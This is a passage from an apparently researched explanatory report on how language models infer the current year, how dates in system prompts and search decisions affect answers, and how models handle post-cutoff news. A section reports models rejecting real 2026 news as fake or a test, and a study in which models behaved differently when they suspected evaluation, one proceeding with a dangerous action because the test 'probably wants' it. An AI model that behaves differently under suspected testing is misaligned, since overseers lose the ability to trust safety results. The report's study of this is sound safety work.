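Knowing how old a model's facts are doesn't tell us what year the model assumes it is. Van Adrichem and colleagues measured the assumed year in two ways, one based on grammar and one on a direct question.

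For the grammar test, they gave a model the words "In 1960 there" and recorded the probabilities of the next word. A model that places 1960 in the past should prefer "was" or "were". They repeated this for each year in a long range. The associative current year is the first year *y* for which

$$P_y(\text{was}) + P_y(\text{were}) < P_y(\text{is}) + P_y(\text{are}) + P_y(\text{will})$$

The test counts present and future verbs together because English often uses the present tense for both, as in "In 2025 there is an election scheduled". These five words received over 90% of the probability on average for each of the 13 models tested, so the test loses little by ignoring other words. A finer version of the test adds a month to the prompt.

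The direct test uses ten prompts. A base model, which has had no post-training and only continues text, gets openings such as "Today, the year is". A chat model gets questions such as "As of today, what is the year?" The declarative current year is the average of the years the model gives, rounded to a whole year. The grammar test needs the model's probabilities, but this test needs only its answers, so it also works on commercial services.

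The researchers compared the grammar test with the Wikipedia method on the 13 base models. Here are seven of them:

| Model | Training data to | Best-matching Wikipedia version | Associative year | Associative month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | September 2020 | March 2020 | 2020 | May 2020 |
| Falcon-RW-7B | early 2023 | January 2020 | 2021 | May 2022 |
| OLMo-7B | early 2023 | early 2020 | 2022 | January 2023 |
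| RedPajama-7B | June 2023 | June 2019 | 2021 | January 2023 |
| OLMo2-1B | December 2023 | October 2018 | 2023 | January 2024 |
| OLMo2-7B | December 2023 | September 2018 | 2024 | January 2029 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | May 2019 | 2022 | April 2023 |

Across all 13 models, the associative year was off from the end of the training data by 0.85 years on average, and the Wikipedia method's estimate was off by 2.71 years. The comparison is a little unfair to the Wikipedia method, which is used to find the best-matching version of one source rather than the end of all the data. On the five Pile models, the two methods were about equally accurate, with average errors of around five and six months. On the other eight, the associative year was off by just over a year and the Wikipedia estimate by about four.

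The month-level test had an average error of 0.75 years. More than half of the total error came from OLMo2-7B, which the test placed in January 2029, five years too late. Without that model, the average error is under five months. The cause of the outlier is unclear. If the probabilities of past and future verbs stay close together for several years, a small change in the prompt could move the crossing point a long way. Looking at the whole curve is safer than relying on the crossing point alone.

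The switch doesn't seem to depend on one phrase, since six other templates gave a similar shift. The researchers also put the verb before the year, as in "The mood was celebratory in 2023" and "The mood is celebratory in 2023". In the six models they tried, the probability of both forms rose towards the cutoff and dropped sharply there.

The results were very different when the researchers asked two sizes of OLMo 2 about 18 things that change regularly, such as the host of the most recent Summer Olympics. The base models gave the answer that was correct at the 2023 cutoff for only 4% of the prompts, and an answer that used to be correct for 81%. A model can therefore use verbs as if the present were 2023 or 2024 and still name the Olympic host from a decade earlier. The formula for undated text would produce this pattern, because pages from every year use "the most recent" for the latest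 winner at the time.

### Where the two years come from

To trace the associative year to its source, van Adrichem and colleagues counted years and verbs in samples of OLMo 2's pretraining data. Its pretraining had two stages, a large general web corpus and then a smaller, more carefully chosen mix. One count covered only the exact words "In [year] there" followed by one of the five verbs. A looser count covered any sentence that contained "in [year]" and one of the verbs. Each count has its own switching year, which the researchers compared with the models':

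| | After first stage | After second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Exact phrase in the data | 2020 | 2024 |
| Same sentence in the data | 2017 | 2023 |
| OLMo2-1B | 2021 | 2023 |
| OLMo2-7B | 2022 | 2024 |

The counts and the models all shifted to later years at the same point in training. The exact-phrase counts were also close to the models' verb probabilities from 1950 to 2050, and both counts fitted better than a baseline that ignored the year. This is good evidence that the associative year comes from the pretraining text, but it is only correlational, because nobody changed the verbs in the pretraining data and retrained the model.

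The match suggests how old pages could affect the result. A page written in 2021 is likely to contain "In 2022 there will be", while one written in 2024 is likely to contain "In 2022 there were". Which verb the model is more likely to use for 2022 depends on how many pages of each kind it was trained on. Many old pages in the corpus should therefore make the associative year earlier, which may be why it was too early for eight of the 13 models and too late for only one.

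The declarative year settles on 2023 only after the first step of post-training. Before that, the base models' answers were scattered, and the models gave their chosen year a probability of only about 5%. Their answers didn't consistently match the most common year after the word "In" in the pretraining data, which was 2008 in the first stage and 2010 in the second. Post-training raised the probability of the chosen year to more than 50%, and 2023 was also the most common year in the post-training examples.

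Shifting the years in the examples shifted the models' answers too, which shows that the match is causal. Van Adrichem and colleagues also removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, which left 76% of the data and no years. The resulting model answered 2021 whenever it gave a year, with a probability of 19%. Training the model to follow instructions was enough to make its answers consistent, but the examples had to contain years for it to settle on 2023.

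If developers pretrain a model on text up to 2026 but reuse conversations from 2024 for post-training, the model may well give the current year as 2024, but the verb tenses it uses could still imply 2025 or 2026.

### Two mechanisms inside one model

After post-training, the two tests usually agree to within about a year. They could agree because the model stores one current year and uses it for both tests, or because the two kinds of training data happen to end at about the same time. Van Adrichem and colleagues examined the internals of OLMo2-7B to find out which explanation is right.

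At each layer, a language model represents each token as a long list of numbers. The researchers searched for a single direction in those numbers that controls the verb. They ran the model on two prompts with different years, such as 1960 and 2040, then copied the value along that direction from the 2040 prompt into the 1960 prompt, at the last token of the year. If the direction controls the verb, the model should then continue the 1960 prompt as though the year were in the future.

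They found such a direction between layers 4 and 22. Copying a random direction gave the expected verb only 14% of the time, which is the share of pairs in which the verb should not change. The search found no such direction in a copy of the network with random weights. In some early layers, the swap also worked over 90% of the time with numbers from sums rather than dates, such as the 1945 in "7 * 8 + 1945 is", so the direction seems to represent a general property of year-like numbers that later layers use for time.

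A second test switched off parts of the network for one token, five neighbouring layers at a time. With the grammar prompts, the largest effects came from switching off the year in the early layers and the last word in the later ones. With direct questions about the date, the tokens and layers that mattered varied with the wording, for example between "What is the current year?" and "Date today:". The most influential token was often the first one in the prompt, whatever it was.

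The associative year thus resembles a remembered fact about each year, while the researchers found no single place that produces the declarative year. Failing to find a shared mechanism is weaker evidence than finding one, and the researchers searched only one model. But weight edits that moved one of the two years left the other nearly unchanged, which also suggests that they are separate.

### An experiment on aggregator pages

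Training text therefore sets the year a model assumes: the year implied by its verbs comes from pretraining, and the year it gives in direct answers comes mostly from post-training. None of these measurements separates aggregator pages from the rest of the web, but the counts suggest that some aggregator pages have little influence on the assumed year. "The euro is trading at 1.1642 dollars today" contains no year, so it adds nothing to either count, while a page headed "Concerts in 2026" might add a lot. Frozen price tables could teach a model old prices without changing the year it assumes, but this is an untested guess.

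The test would be an ablation, which means training the same model with and without one component. It could follow the method of Longpre and colleagues, who divided the Pile into nine groups of sources, removed one group at a time, and trained a new model on what was left. Removing Common Crawl hurt question answering the most, but it also removed 27% of the data, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the kind of text from the effect of the amount.

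Existing models for single years don't solve the problem either. *What Improves During Pretraining?* (2026) uses models that share a design and a training recipe but learned from different yearly snapshots. Every kind of page changes between two snapshots, so a difference between the models can't be blamed on price tables. An experiment on aggregator pages would need something like this:

1. Take a corpus that keeps its crawl dates, such as FineWeb, and use a classifier to mark the aggregator pages. Check a sample by hand, since page-level labels miss tickers and sidebars.
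2. Train models with the same recipe on the same number of tokens. One gets the usual share of aggregator pages, one gets none and one gets twice as many. Fill the gaps with other pages from the same crawl months, because otherwise the change would also alter the mix of dates.
3. Train another model on the usual share, with the crawl date written at the top of each aggregator page. If this removes the effect, the missing date was the problem and not the page's content.
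4. Repeat each run with several random starting points, to see how much the results vary by chance.
5. Measure the verb curve, the declarative year, the effective cutoff for Wikipedia and the answers to questions about prices and rankings whose history is known.

The models wouldn't have to be very large. The effect of old pretraining data nearly disappeared at 20 million parameters, but *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* detected it at 411 million. Van Adrichem and colleagues did their post-training experiments on a model with about a billion parameters.

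If every model is post-trained on the same conversations full of references to 2026, they will probably all give 2026 as the current year, whatever their web pages contained. The experiment should therefore include a version of the post-training data with the years removed, so that any influence of the web pages on the declarative year can show.

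## Telling a deployed model the date

A model that learned in post-training to say the year is 2026 will still say so in 2027 unless someone tells it otherwise. Developers therefore give the model the current date whenever people use it. This can work very well for direct questions about the date, but it is less reliable for other behavior that depends on the date.

### How the date gets into the prompt

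One way to tell a deployed model the date is to write it in the system prompt. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company's website and mobile apps do this at the start of every conversation. These prompts don't apply to its API, through which other companies' software uses the model, so developers who build on it have to add the date themselves.

Open models usually come with a chat template, a short script that joins the system prompt and the messages into the text that the model reads. The template can add a line with the date. Developers can also provide a time tool, a function that the model can call to read the clock.

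A date written at the start of a conversation will be wrong if the user returns to that conversation the next day. A time tool stays accurate but helps only if the model calls it, and a model that treats 2024 as the current year may never do so.

A chat template with a fixed default date can give a model the wrong date without producing an error. Meta's template for Llama 3.1, an open model from 2024, fills in 26 July 2024 if the calling software supplies no date. On 1 December 2026, that default is 858 days old. If a user then asks how many days remain until an invoice is due on 15 December 2026, the right answer is 14, but counting from the default date gives 872. Developers can catch this by checking the finished text that reaches the model, not only the system prompt they wrote.

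### What current prompts contain

Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), an Indonesian page that reproduces the prompt in English, includes the version of 9 November 2026. The prompt gives the end of May 2026 as the model's reliable knowledge cutoff and has a placeholder for the current date and time, which software fills in. Under the prompt, the model should answer as a well-informed person from May 2026 would if talking to someone from the current date. If a user asks who holds an office, the model should give its latest information, add that this may be out of date and suggest a web search. If a user mentions an event after the cutoff and the model can't search, it should neither confirm nor deny the event.

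The prompt also describes a few newer events. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 because of US export controls, and it restored access on 1 July. The prompt states that this notice is the model's only source for these events and instructs the model to look for newer information when it can search.

Facts in a prompt go out of date too. The 30 October version listed Claude Fable 5.1 among the newest models, and Anthropic replaced it with 5.2 ten days later. Both versions call one arrangement "very recent" without giving a date, which creates the same problem as "today" on a stored web page.

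Google's recommended lines for Gemini 3 Flash, reproduced in a guide by Tabbit, deal mainly with search. They tell the model to follow the supplied date when it writes search queries, since a model that defaults to 2024 might search for the best phones of 2024. They also give the cutoff, January 2025, and add, "Remember it is 2026 this year." The guide warns that the application should replace the year each time it runs. Earlier copies have 2025, so a developer who pasted one in without updating it has been giving the model the wrong year since 1 January 2026.

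### What a date in the prompt changes

Van Adrichem and colleagues measured how far a prompt can move a model's assumed year by using the system prompt "The current year is ..." with every year from 1900 to 2250. They tested two versions of OLMo 2, each with about a billion parameters. One had ordinary post-training, and the other was post-trained on examples that included the system prompt "The current year is 2023".

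| Post-training | Declarative year correct | Average error | Associative year correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50.7% | 6.82 years | 1.4% |
| With a dated system prompt | 94.6% | 0.45 years | 1.7% |

Practice with a dated prompt made the year the model states (the declarative year) much more accurate, even though every practice example used the same date. The year its verbs imply (the associative year) hardly changed, staying between 2019 and 2030 whatever the prompt contained. The 1.7% figure is only six of the 351 years.

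The researchers also tried changing the model itself. They fine-tuned eight copies on post-training examples with shifted years, as described earlier, and tested two kinds of weight editing, which changes a small part of a model's parameters directly. One edit, with a method called ROME, targeted the single statement "The current year is ...". The other, with a method called MEMIT, targeted the links between many years and their verbs. In each cell below, the declarative year comes before the slash and the associative year after it:

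| Target | Date in prompt, after dated training | Fine-tuning on shifted years | Edit of the stated year | Edit of the verb links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 / 2022 | 1988 / 2020 | 1988 / 2023 | 2023 / 1988 |
| 2017 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2022 | 2022 / 2017 |
| 2029 | 2029 / 2029 | 2030 / 2029 | 2029 / 2022 | 2023 / 2029 |
| 2041 | 2041 / 2024 | 2041 / 2040 | 2041 / 2020 | 2023 / 2041 |
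| 2058 | 2058 / 2030 | 2058 / 2050 | 2058 / 2022 | 2023 / 2060 |
| 2223 | 2223 / 2023 | 2223 / 2022 | 2223 / 2020 | 2022 / 2223 |

Fine-tuning moved the associative year for some targets fairly near the original year, but for the most distant targets the associative year fell back to about 2020. Each weight edit moved the year it targeted and left the other year almost unchanged. The two edits are reported separately, so combining them in one model is an obvious next experiment.

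A correct switching year can hide poor verb choices. For this reason it helps to look at a second score, the average over all years *y* of

$$-\ln P_y(\text{correct tense})$$

where the correct tense is past before the target year and present or future from then on. A perfect model scores 0. Assuming natural logarithms, a model that always gave the two tenses equal probability would score about 0.69. With 2029 in the prompt, the model with dated training switched in exactly the right year but scored 0.91, which is worse than a coin toss. The copy fine-tuned for 2041 missed the target by only one year and scored 1.24. The edits of the verb links scored between 0.00 and 0.10.

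Other models vary widely. These are the shares of the 351 target years that a system prompt set exactly:

| Model | Declarative year | Associative year |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3, 1B | 28.8% | 1.4% |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3.5, 0.8B | 57.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3.5, 2B | 34.5% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3.5, 4B | 100% | 0.6% |
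| Qwen3.5, 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5, 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

A larger model isn't necessarily better at stating the year it is given. Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters did so almost every time, but the version with 27 billion did so less than a third of the time. Most of the tested years, such as 1923, are unrealistic for a real product, so it matters little whether a model accepts them. The table doesn't show results for the few years just after each model's training data ends, which are the ones most developers need, so they would have to test those years on their own model.

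### Does the associative year matter?

The tendency in the models' verb tenses may be little more than a grammatical pattern. The model with dated training usually states the right year whatever its verbs would suggest, and a user who asks for a date gets the one given to the model. The tendency also seems to depend on the year being written as a number. Van Adrichem and colleagues replaced the number with 29 named events, in openings such as "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there". Four OLMo 2 models trained on data up to 2023 mostly continued in the past tense, even for events in 2026 and 2028. If a single stored sense of the present controlled the models' verbs, those later events should have produced "will be". But the models may have lacked information about when the events would take place, or "During the ..." may nearly always lead to a past verb.

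On the other hand, people use language models to write a great deal of text. A model with the right date in its prompt might still draft a report in December 2026 that says a conference held that spring "will" take place. The experiments measured only the next word after a short opening, so they don't show how often such mistakes appear in longer answers.

The associative year could also affect how a model treats recent documents. If the model assigns low probability to phrases such as "In 2026 there were", it might be more likely to treat a genuine news report as fiction. Nobody seems to have tested this, but one could use the edit of the verb links to move the associative year from 2023 to 2026, leave the declarative year unchanged, and count how often the model treats genuine articles from 2026 as suspect. If the count stayed the same, the associative year would probably affect only style.

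### How a date reaches a remembered fact

Choosing a verb is a fairly simple use of a date. To answer "Who was president of South Korea in 2004?", a model has to use the year to pick one name from several it has learned. Attention heads, small components that each carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, do part of this work.

Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Does Time Have Its Place?*, looked for attention heads that matter only for facts that change over time. In three small chat models, they traced the internal connections that the right answer depended on, both for questions about a given year and for questions about unchanging facts. In Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, two heads appeared almost every time for questions about a given year and never for the others. The researchers call these temporal heads. Each of the other two models had one.

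Switching these heads off lowered the average probability of the right answer by 2.6 to 9.4 percentage points for facts tied to a year. For unchanging facts, the probability changed by less than one point. Llama 2 often gave an answer from another year instead, such as an earlier or later president. The heads also responded, though less strongly, when the prompt replaced "In 2004" with "In the year the Summer Olympics were held in Athens".

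Park and colleagues corrected some mistakes by copying a head's output from a prompt that the model answered correctly and adding it to one that it got wrong. In one case the answer changed from Vladimir Putin to Dmitry Medvedev, who was president of Russia in the year in question. But the models could still recall most dated facts without the heads, so the date must also affect the answer in other ways.

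*Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) traces two such routes in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It uses prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", where the right answer is Real Madrid, or Juventus if the year is changed to 2020.

In one route, the tokens of "Cristiano Ronaldo" take in information from the year in the early and middle layers, so the model's representation of the player comes to favor his team in that year. To check this, the researchers copied that representation from a prompt about one year into a prompt about another. This raised the score of the first year's team and lowered the score of the second year's, while the scores of his other teams hardly changed. The effect was mostly specific to the person, since a general "2020" signal estimated from other people recovered at most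 about a quarter of it.

The other route skips the name. From the middle layers onward, information passes directly from the year to the last word of the prompt ("for"), and later layers use it to favor a team. Copying only this signal from one prompt to the other recovered 37% to 49% of the difference between the two answers. When the researchers kept the later processing from responding to the signal, the recovery fell to 1% or less.

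To find out how the routes combine, they blocked all access to the year and then reopened it for the name, for the last word, or for both. If *G* is the resulting gain in the right answer's lead over a wrong one, then

$$G_{\text{name}} + G_{\text{last word}} \approx G_{\text{both}}$$

The two sides differed by less than 5% in three models and by 7% in the fourth. Both routes contributed on most questions. The route through the name supplied 64% to 75% of the combined gain for questions about who held a position, and 20% to 46% for questions about sports teams.

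These experiments help explain how a date in the prompt can correct an answer, since the year selects from the values the model has stored. Niwa and colleagues kept only cases where the model already gave correct answers for at least two years, so they didn't test dates after the cutoff.

All their prompts also put the year in the same sentence as the question. A date in a system prompt may be thousands of words away, and it gives the present day rather than the year a question is about. It does come before the person's name, as the route through the name requires, but no one has tested whether the same routes carry it. Until someone does, it seems sensible for software to repeat the date in the question when the answer depends on it, as in "As of December 2026, who is the finance minister?"

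### Asking a model to forget recent years

Researchers have also used prompts to make models act as if the date were earlier. If this works, they could test forecasts on past events this way instead of training a separate model for each year, as DatedGPT does. The results also show how much of a model's behavior a date in the prompt can affect.

In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prompted three large models to act as if their knowledge ended on an earlier date. They prepared 675 questions about facts, 303 about words whose meaning had changed, and 689 about events changed by something that happened after the pretended cutoff. With a 2010 cutoff, for example, "TikTok" should mean the sound of a clock. With a 2018 cutoff, a model should give 2020 as the year of the Tokyo Olympics, because the pandemic that delayed the Games to 2021 had not yet happened.

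The prompts worked for 82.5% of the factual questions and 70.0% of the words, but only 19.2% of the altered events. A model could avoid naming a later president when asked about presidents, but was much worse at leaving out the pandemic when the question mentioned only the Olympics. Models trained to reason at length did better on these indirect questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 70% to 72% of them, compared with 13% to 15% for DeepSeek-V3, which lacks that training.

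*Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, a follow-up by Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), found that a model does better if it first restates its cutoff in one short sentence. This raised GPT-4o's strict score on the indirect questions from 50.5% to 64.6%, and adding a short summary of what was known at the cutoff raised it further to 66.4%. Asking GPT-4o to "think step by step" instead lowered the score to 25.1%, perhaps because the written steps brought up later events. The same request made almost no difference to gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model.

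These percentages depend heavily on the choice of questions. With the same prompt and a similar measure, GPT-4o succeeded on 14% of the indirect questions in the original study and 57% in the follow-up, which kept only questions that all its models could answer without a cutoff. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a more demanding test. It compared nine models' forecasts on 470 real questions and found that pretending not to know an outcome does not give the same results as really not knowing it.

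A deployed model must allow for changes it has never read about, whereas the models in the experiments had to ignore things they knew. The gap between direct and indirect questions could still appear, though. A model that correctly gives the date as December 2026 may still recommend an outdated phone as the newest on sale because the question doesn't mention a date. Having the model restate the date and its cutoff before it answers might help here too, but the experiments tested only pretended cutoffs in the past.

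### When a model doesn't believe the date

Sometimes a model rejects the date altogether. In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had early access to Gemini 3, posted that it "refused to believe me that it is 2025". According to the post, which van Adrichem and colleagues cite, the model kept generating reasons why he must be tricking it and labeled real articles and images as fake. Karpathy suspected that his version had an out-of-date system prompt, and he later noticed that he hadn't turned on its search tool. After he turned it on, the model accepted the year.

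Two months earlier, the programmer Simon Willison had posted a similar case with Nano Banana, Google's image model. He asked about key events of December 2024 and got a reply that this date was in the future. Post-training data in which 2024 was still the present could explain this error. Missing data can't easily explain it, since the model's documented training cutoff was June 2025.

In February 2026, another user looked at the reasoning that Gemini 3 Pro displays alongside its answers. When a search returned news from 2026, the reasoning described the results as possible satire, an alternate reality or a simulation. In one case it treated the correct date in the prompt as further evidence of a test. The final answers were nearly always reasonable, so a user who read only the answers might have noticed only a delay.

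These are all individual observations. People are more likely to post a strange conversation than an ordinary one, and the reasoning a model displays may not match what determines its answer. No published test seems to measure how often models reject a correct date, so it is unclear how common the problem was or whether newer models still have it.

Some newer studies count how often models suspect a test for any reason. *SayDo* (2026) had models control simulated robots, sometimes with dangerous instructions. Among the dangerous tasks with visible reasoning, the model appeared to suspect a test in 19% of those with a single reply and 6% of those where it controlled the robot step by step. Most of these suspicions came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Summaries of Claude Fable 5.2's reasoning contained none, though a summary can leave such remarks out. The study didn't vary the date, so it can't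 show whether a date would raise suspicion.

It does show why such suspicion is a problem for safety testing. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of those where it didn't. Suppose those rates hold generally, and the model suspects a test in 40% of trials but only 10% of real use. The trials would then give an unsafe rate of

$$0.4 \times 24\% + 0.6 \times 39\% = 33\%$$

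while the rate in real use would be 37.5%. The suspicion may not cause the difference, since an obvious hazard could both look like a test and be easier to refuse. In one *SayDo* episode, the model's reasoning identified a test, noted that refusing might be correct, and then went ahead with a pour because the test "probably wants the pour done".

If a model takes any page from 2026 as a sign that it is being tested, it may behave in real use as it does in tests, and the test results could match its real behavior quite well. But if the developer then corrects the model's sense of the date, the suspicion may disappear from real use, in which case the earlier results no longer apply. Researchers who search such a model's reasoning for words such as "simulated" would also find many cases where it was reacting only to a date.

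### Possible causes

The simplest explanation is that the model starts with a strong expectation that it is still 2024. Another is that developers have trained it to resist false claims by users, and it also resists true claims that sound false. A third is that its training included many artificial scenarios with invented documents and future dates, so a surprising news page looks like part of another one.

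Bayes' rule shows how these could interact. Suppose a model's training makes 2024 ninety-nine times as likely as 2026 to be the current year, and it then reads an article dated 2026:

$$\frac{P(2026 \mid \text{article})}{P(2024 \mid \text{article})} = \frac{1}{99} \times \frac{P(\text{article} \mid 2026)}{P(\text{article} \mid 2024)}$$

If genuine articles from 2026 are a thousand times as common as fakes written in 2024, the odds become about ten to one that the year is 2026. If training on invented documents has reduced that ratio to ten, the same starting expectation leads to odds of about ten to one against. More articles may not help, because someone who can invent one for a test can invent twenty. A language model doesn't necessarily calculate like this, but the example shows that distrust of the documents, and not only a fixed assumption about the year, could lead a model to reject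 the correct date.

The explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | Disbelief should be strongest when | A test |
|---|---|---|
| Old expectation about the date | the date is far past the year the model assumes | post-train copies on conversations with later years and see whether it disappears |
| Training to resist false claims | a user makes the claim | give the same claim through a user, the system prompt and a search tool |
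| Training on artificial scenarios | the content is surprising or resembles an exercise | compare versions saved before and after that stage of training |

The tests should also pair routine and surprising news from the same day. If a model accepts a report about a bus timetable but rejects one about the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, the date alone can't explain the rejection.

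The existing cases may have more than one cause. Karpathy's version rejected what he told it but accepted search results, which fits training to resist users' claims. The reports from February describe doubts about search results even with the right date in the prompt, which better fits an old expectation or artificial scenarios.

### A sample prompt

The following system prompt is for an invented model whose training data ends in June 2026. Software fills in the dates and calculates the gap each time a conversation starts.

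> The current date is Tuesday, 1 December 2026 (UTC). Use it to work out ages, deadlines and how long ago something happened. Your training data ends in June 2026, about five months ago, and you may know little about the last few months before that cutoff. Prices, officeholders, software versions and the news may have changed since. Expect to see documents and search results from July to December 2026. A date in this period, or a surprising event, is not by itself a sign that a document is fake or that this is a test. Judge the document by its source. If an answer may have changed, search for it and use the current date in the query. If you can't search, give your latest information and the month it comes from.

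The first paragraph gives the model the year to state and use in calculations. The weekday helps it interpret "next Friday", and the time zone makes clear which day it is around midnight. The second paragraph gives the reported cutoff and notes that the model's knowledge may become sparser before that date. Without the second paragraph, the model might treat the current date as its cutoff.

The third paragraph states the gap between the two dates, so the model doesn't have to work out that its facts are five months old. The examples matter because many questions about prices or officeholders don't mention a date. The fourth paragraph addresses the Gemini problem with a notice that newer documents will appear. It still includes an instruction to judge the source, because some documents dated 2026 are fake.

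The prompt's last paragraph is an instruction for handling facts that may be out of date. It does not include a general order such as "do not guess", because Google Cloud warns in its guide to Gemini 3 that such instructions can make the model fail at basic logic or arithmetic, which it needs to work with dates. Developers should test the whole prompt on their own model with dates a month, six months and two years past the cutoff, and compare the results with those from a prompt that contains only the date.

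## Deciding when to search and which retrieved pages still hold

The sample prompt includes an instruction to search whenever an answer may have changed. Searching for everything takes time and money, so the model, or the software around it, has to judge which answers may have changed. It then has to judge which of the retrieved pages are still true. Without a search, the model may give an outdated answer from memory. Searching can also introduce an error if the model replaces its own correct answer with an outdated one from a web page.

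### Predicting how long a fact lasts

One way to decide is to estimate how long the answer is likely to stay true, which Zhang and Choi (2023) call fact duration prediction in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*. For example, the statement "The last Summer Olympic Games were held in Athens" stays true for four years. They trained BERT, an older Google language model, on examples from Wikidata, a public database that records when an office changed hands or a player changed football clubs. They also used news articles that mention a length of time, such as a 12-month contract.

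Their system compares the predicted duration *d* with the gap *g* between the end of the training data and the day of the question. It then lowers the model's original confidence *c* in its answer:

$$c_{\text{adjusted}} = c \times P(d \ge g)$$

Suppose a model is 80% confident about which club a footballer plays for, and its training data ended three years ago. If the system estimates a 45% chance that such a fact lasts at least three years, the confidence falls to 0.8 × 0.45 = 36%. The same estimate can trigger a search. Zhang and Choi search when the chance that the fact has changed is at least 50%, so they would search here, where it is 55%.

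The test used 322 questions from real Google searches, and the answers to 157 of them changed between 2018 and 2021. A T5 model trained on the 2018 answers got 36.0% right when graded against the 2018 answers and 17.4% when graded against the 2021 answers. On the 2021 answers, its confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 26.5 percentage points. The adjustment cut this gap to 13.1 points, and knowing exactly which answers had changed would have cut it to 11.6.

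The duration estimates were rough. About 65% were within three years of the truth, compared with 11% for a baseline that always guessed the average, and the mean error was more than eight years. They were still useful for deciding when to search:

| Method | Correct for 2021 | Questions searched |
|---|---|---|
| T5 from memory | 17.4% | 0% |
| Always search a 2021 copy of Wikipedia | 19.6% | 100% |
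| Search if the fact has probably changed | 20.5% | 45.7% |

The last two rows differ by only about three questions, so selective searching was probably no more accurate than constant searching. But it did about as well with less than half the searches.

The method ignores when a fact became true. Suppose a mayor with a four-year term took office in January 2022, a model's training data ended in June 2025, and someone asks for the mayor's name in June 2026. Only one year has passed since the training data ended, which is less than the predicted duration of four years, so the system accepts the model's answer even though the term ended in January 2026. Adding the duration to the start date would have shown that the term was over. Zhang and Choi mention this correction but didn't use it.

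### Sorting questions by how often their answers change

A simpler method uses only the question. *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (Pletenev, Marina and colleagues, 2025) divides questions into evergreen ones, whose answers stay the same, and mutable ones, whose answers change. Trained linguists labeled questions that people had asked an AI chat assistant and wrote the answers. Most of these questions were mutable, so the researchers added 1,449 generated evergreen ones, for a total of 4,757, and translated the set from Russian into six other languages.

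They trained a small classifier, EG-E5, on 3,487 of the questions and tested it on the rest. Its average F1 score, which here measures how well it sorts both kinds of question, was 0.906. The best of 12 general language models, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.875. GPT-4.1 scored 0.807, and random guessing would have scored 0.637. The comparison favors EG-E5, which was trained on thousands of questions labeled by the same team, while the general models had ten examples in their prompts.

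The classifier EG-E5 labeled evergreen questions as mutable about twice as often as it labeled mutable questions as evergreen. The first error is less harmful in a search system. Treating the area of Liechtenstein as mutable leads to one needless search, but treating "What is the most popular social network in the world?" as evergreen can produce an outdated answer. Some questions cannot be sorted from their wording alone. For example, the number of books an author has written is fixed if the author is dead, but the classifier may not have that information.

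Pletenev and colleagues also put 400 of the questions to GPT-4o through its website and recorded when it searched. Whether a question was evergreen predicted searching much better than models' uncertainty about their answers did. The correlations were 0.66 for the linguists' evergreen labels, 0.77 for the classifier's predictions, and at most 0.36 for the uncertainty measures. The product was therefore already searching mainly for questions whose answers change, whether or not OpenAI designed it to.

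The label "mutable" covers both an exchange rate and the name of the current pope, which change at very different rates. In *How often do Answers Change?*, Piryani, Mert and Jatowt (2026) replace the two labels with twelve, from "within an hour" to "never". They also mark the 1,121 of their 4,031 questions whose rate of change depends on the circumstances. For example, the leader of the Olympic medal table can change within hours during the Games but stays the same for years between them.

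Models often get the finer labels wrong. Without examples in the prompt, six open models chose the right class for 29% to 40% of the questions and came within one class for 60% to 76%. The labels are also uncertain, since Llama 3.3 produced them, by classifying each question 13 times, and human annotators agreed with them 76% of the time. When the 13 answers differed, the researchers generally took this as a sign that the rate depends on circumstances, but the differences may just reflect Llama's uncertainty.

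Even a correct label describes only how often an answer normally changes. Nicolás Maduro had been president of Venezuela since 2013, so at the end of 2025 an estimate based on past changes would have given little reason to check whether he still held office.

### The Maduro case

On 3 January 2026, US forces attacked Caracas and captured Maduro. Hours later, Brian Barrett of *WIRED* magazine asked several AI services about it. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity, an AI search service, also denied it and said any such claims probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios.

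*WIRED* called these answers "expected behavior", because a model's training data doesn't cover events after its cutoff, which was September 2024 for the version of ChatGPT that Barrett used. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University disagreed in *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2026). Its researchers asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, and it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center blamed inconsistent decisions about when to search.

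Both readings explain part of the error. The cutoff explains why the model lacked information about the capture, but not why a product with a search tool didn't search for it. The psychologist Gary Marcus notes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google got the same story right. Their models couldn't have learned about it in training either, which supports the Tow Center's view.

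The correct answer on 5 January is weaker evidence that the decision to search varies from one attempt to the next, because OpenAI may have fixed the error by then. Marcus tried ChatGPT a couple of hours after reading of Barrett's test and wrote that OpenAI had "apparently already patched this particular problem". Asking the same question many times within an hour and logging each search would have separated the two explanations.

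Perplexity's error may have had another cause. A spokesman told *WIRED* that Perplexity's software had flagged the question as "likely fraud". According to CJR, the system uses fewer computing resources on questions flagged this way, which can leave it with stale data. A true but surprising event could therefore get less checking than a routine one, even though it needs more.

Developers could guard against such denials by having the software run a search before a model tells a user that a recent event didn't happen. The model's lack of any memory of the event is not evidence about what happened after its training cutoff.

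### How often a search returns outdated pages

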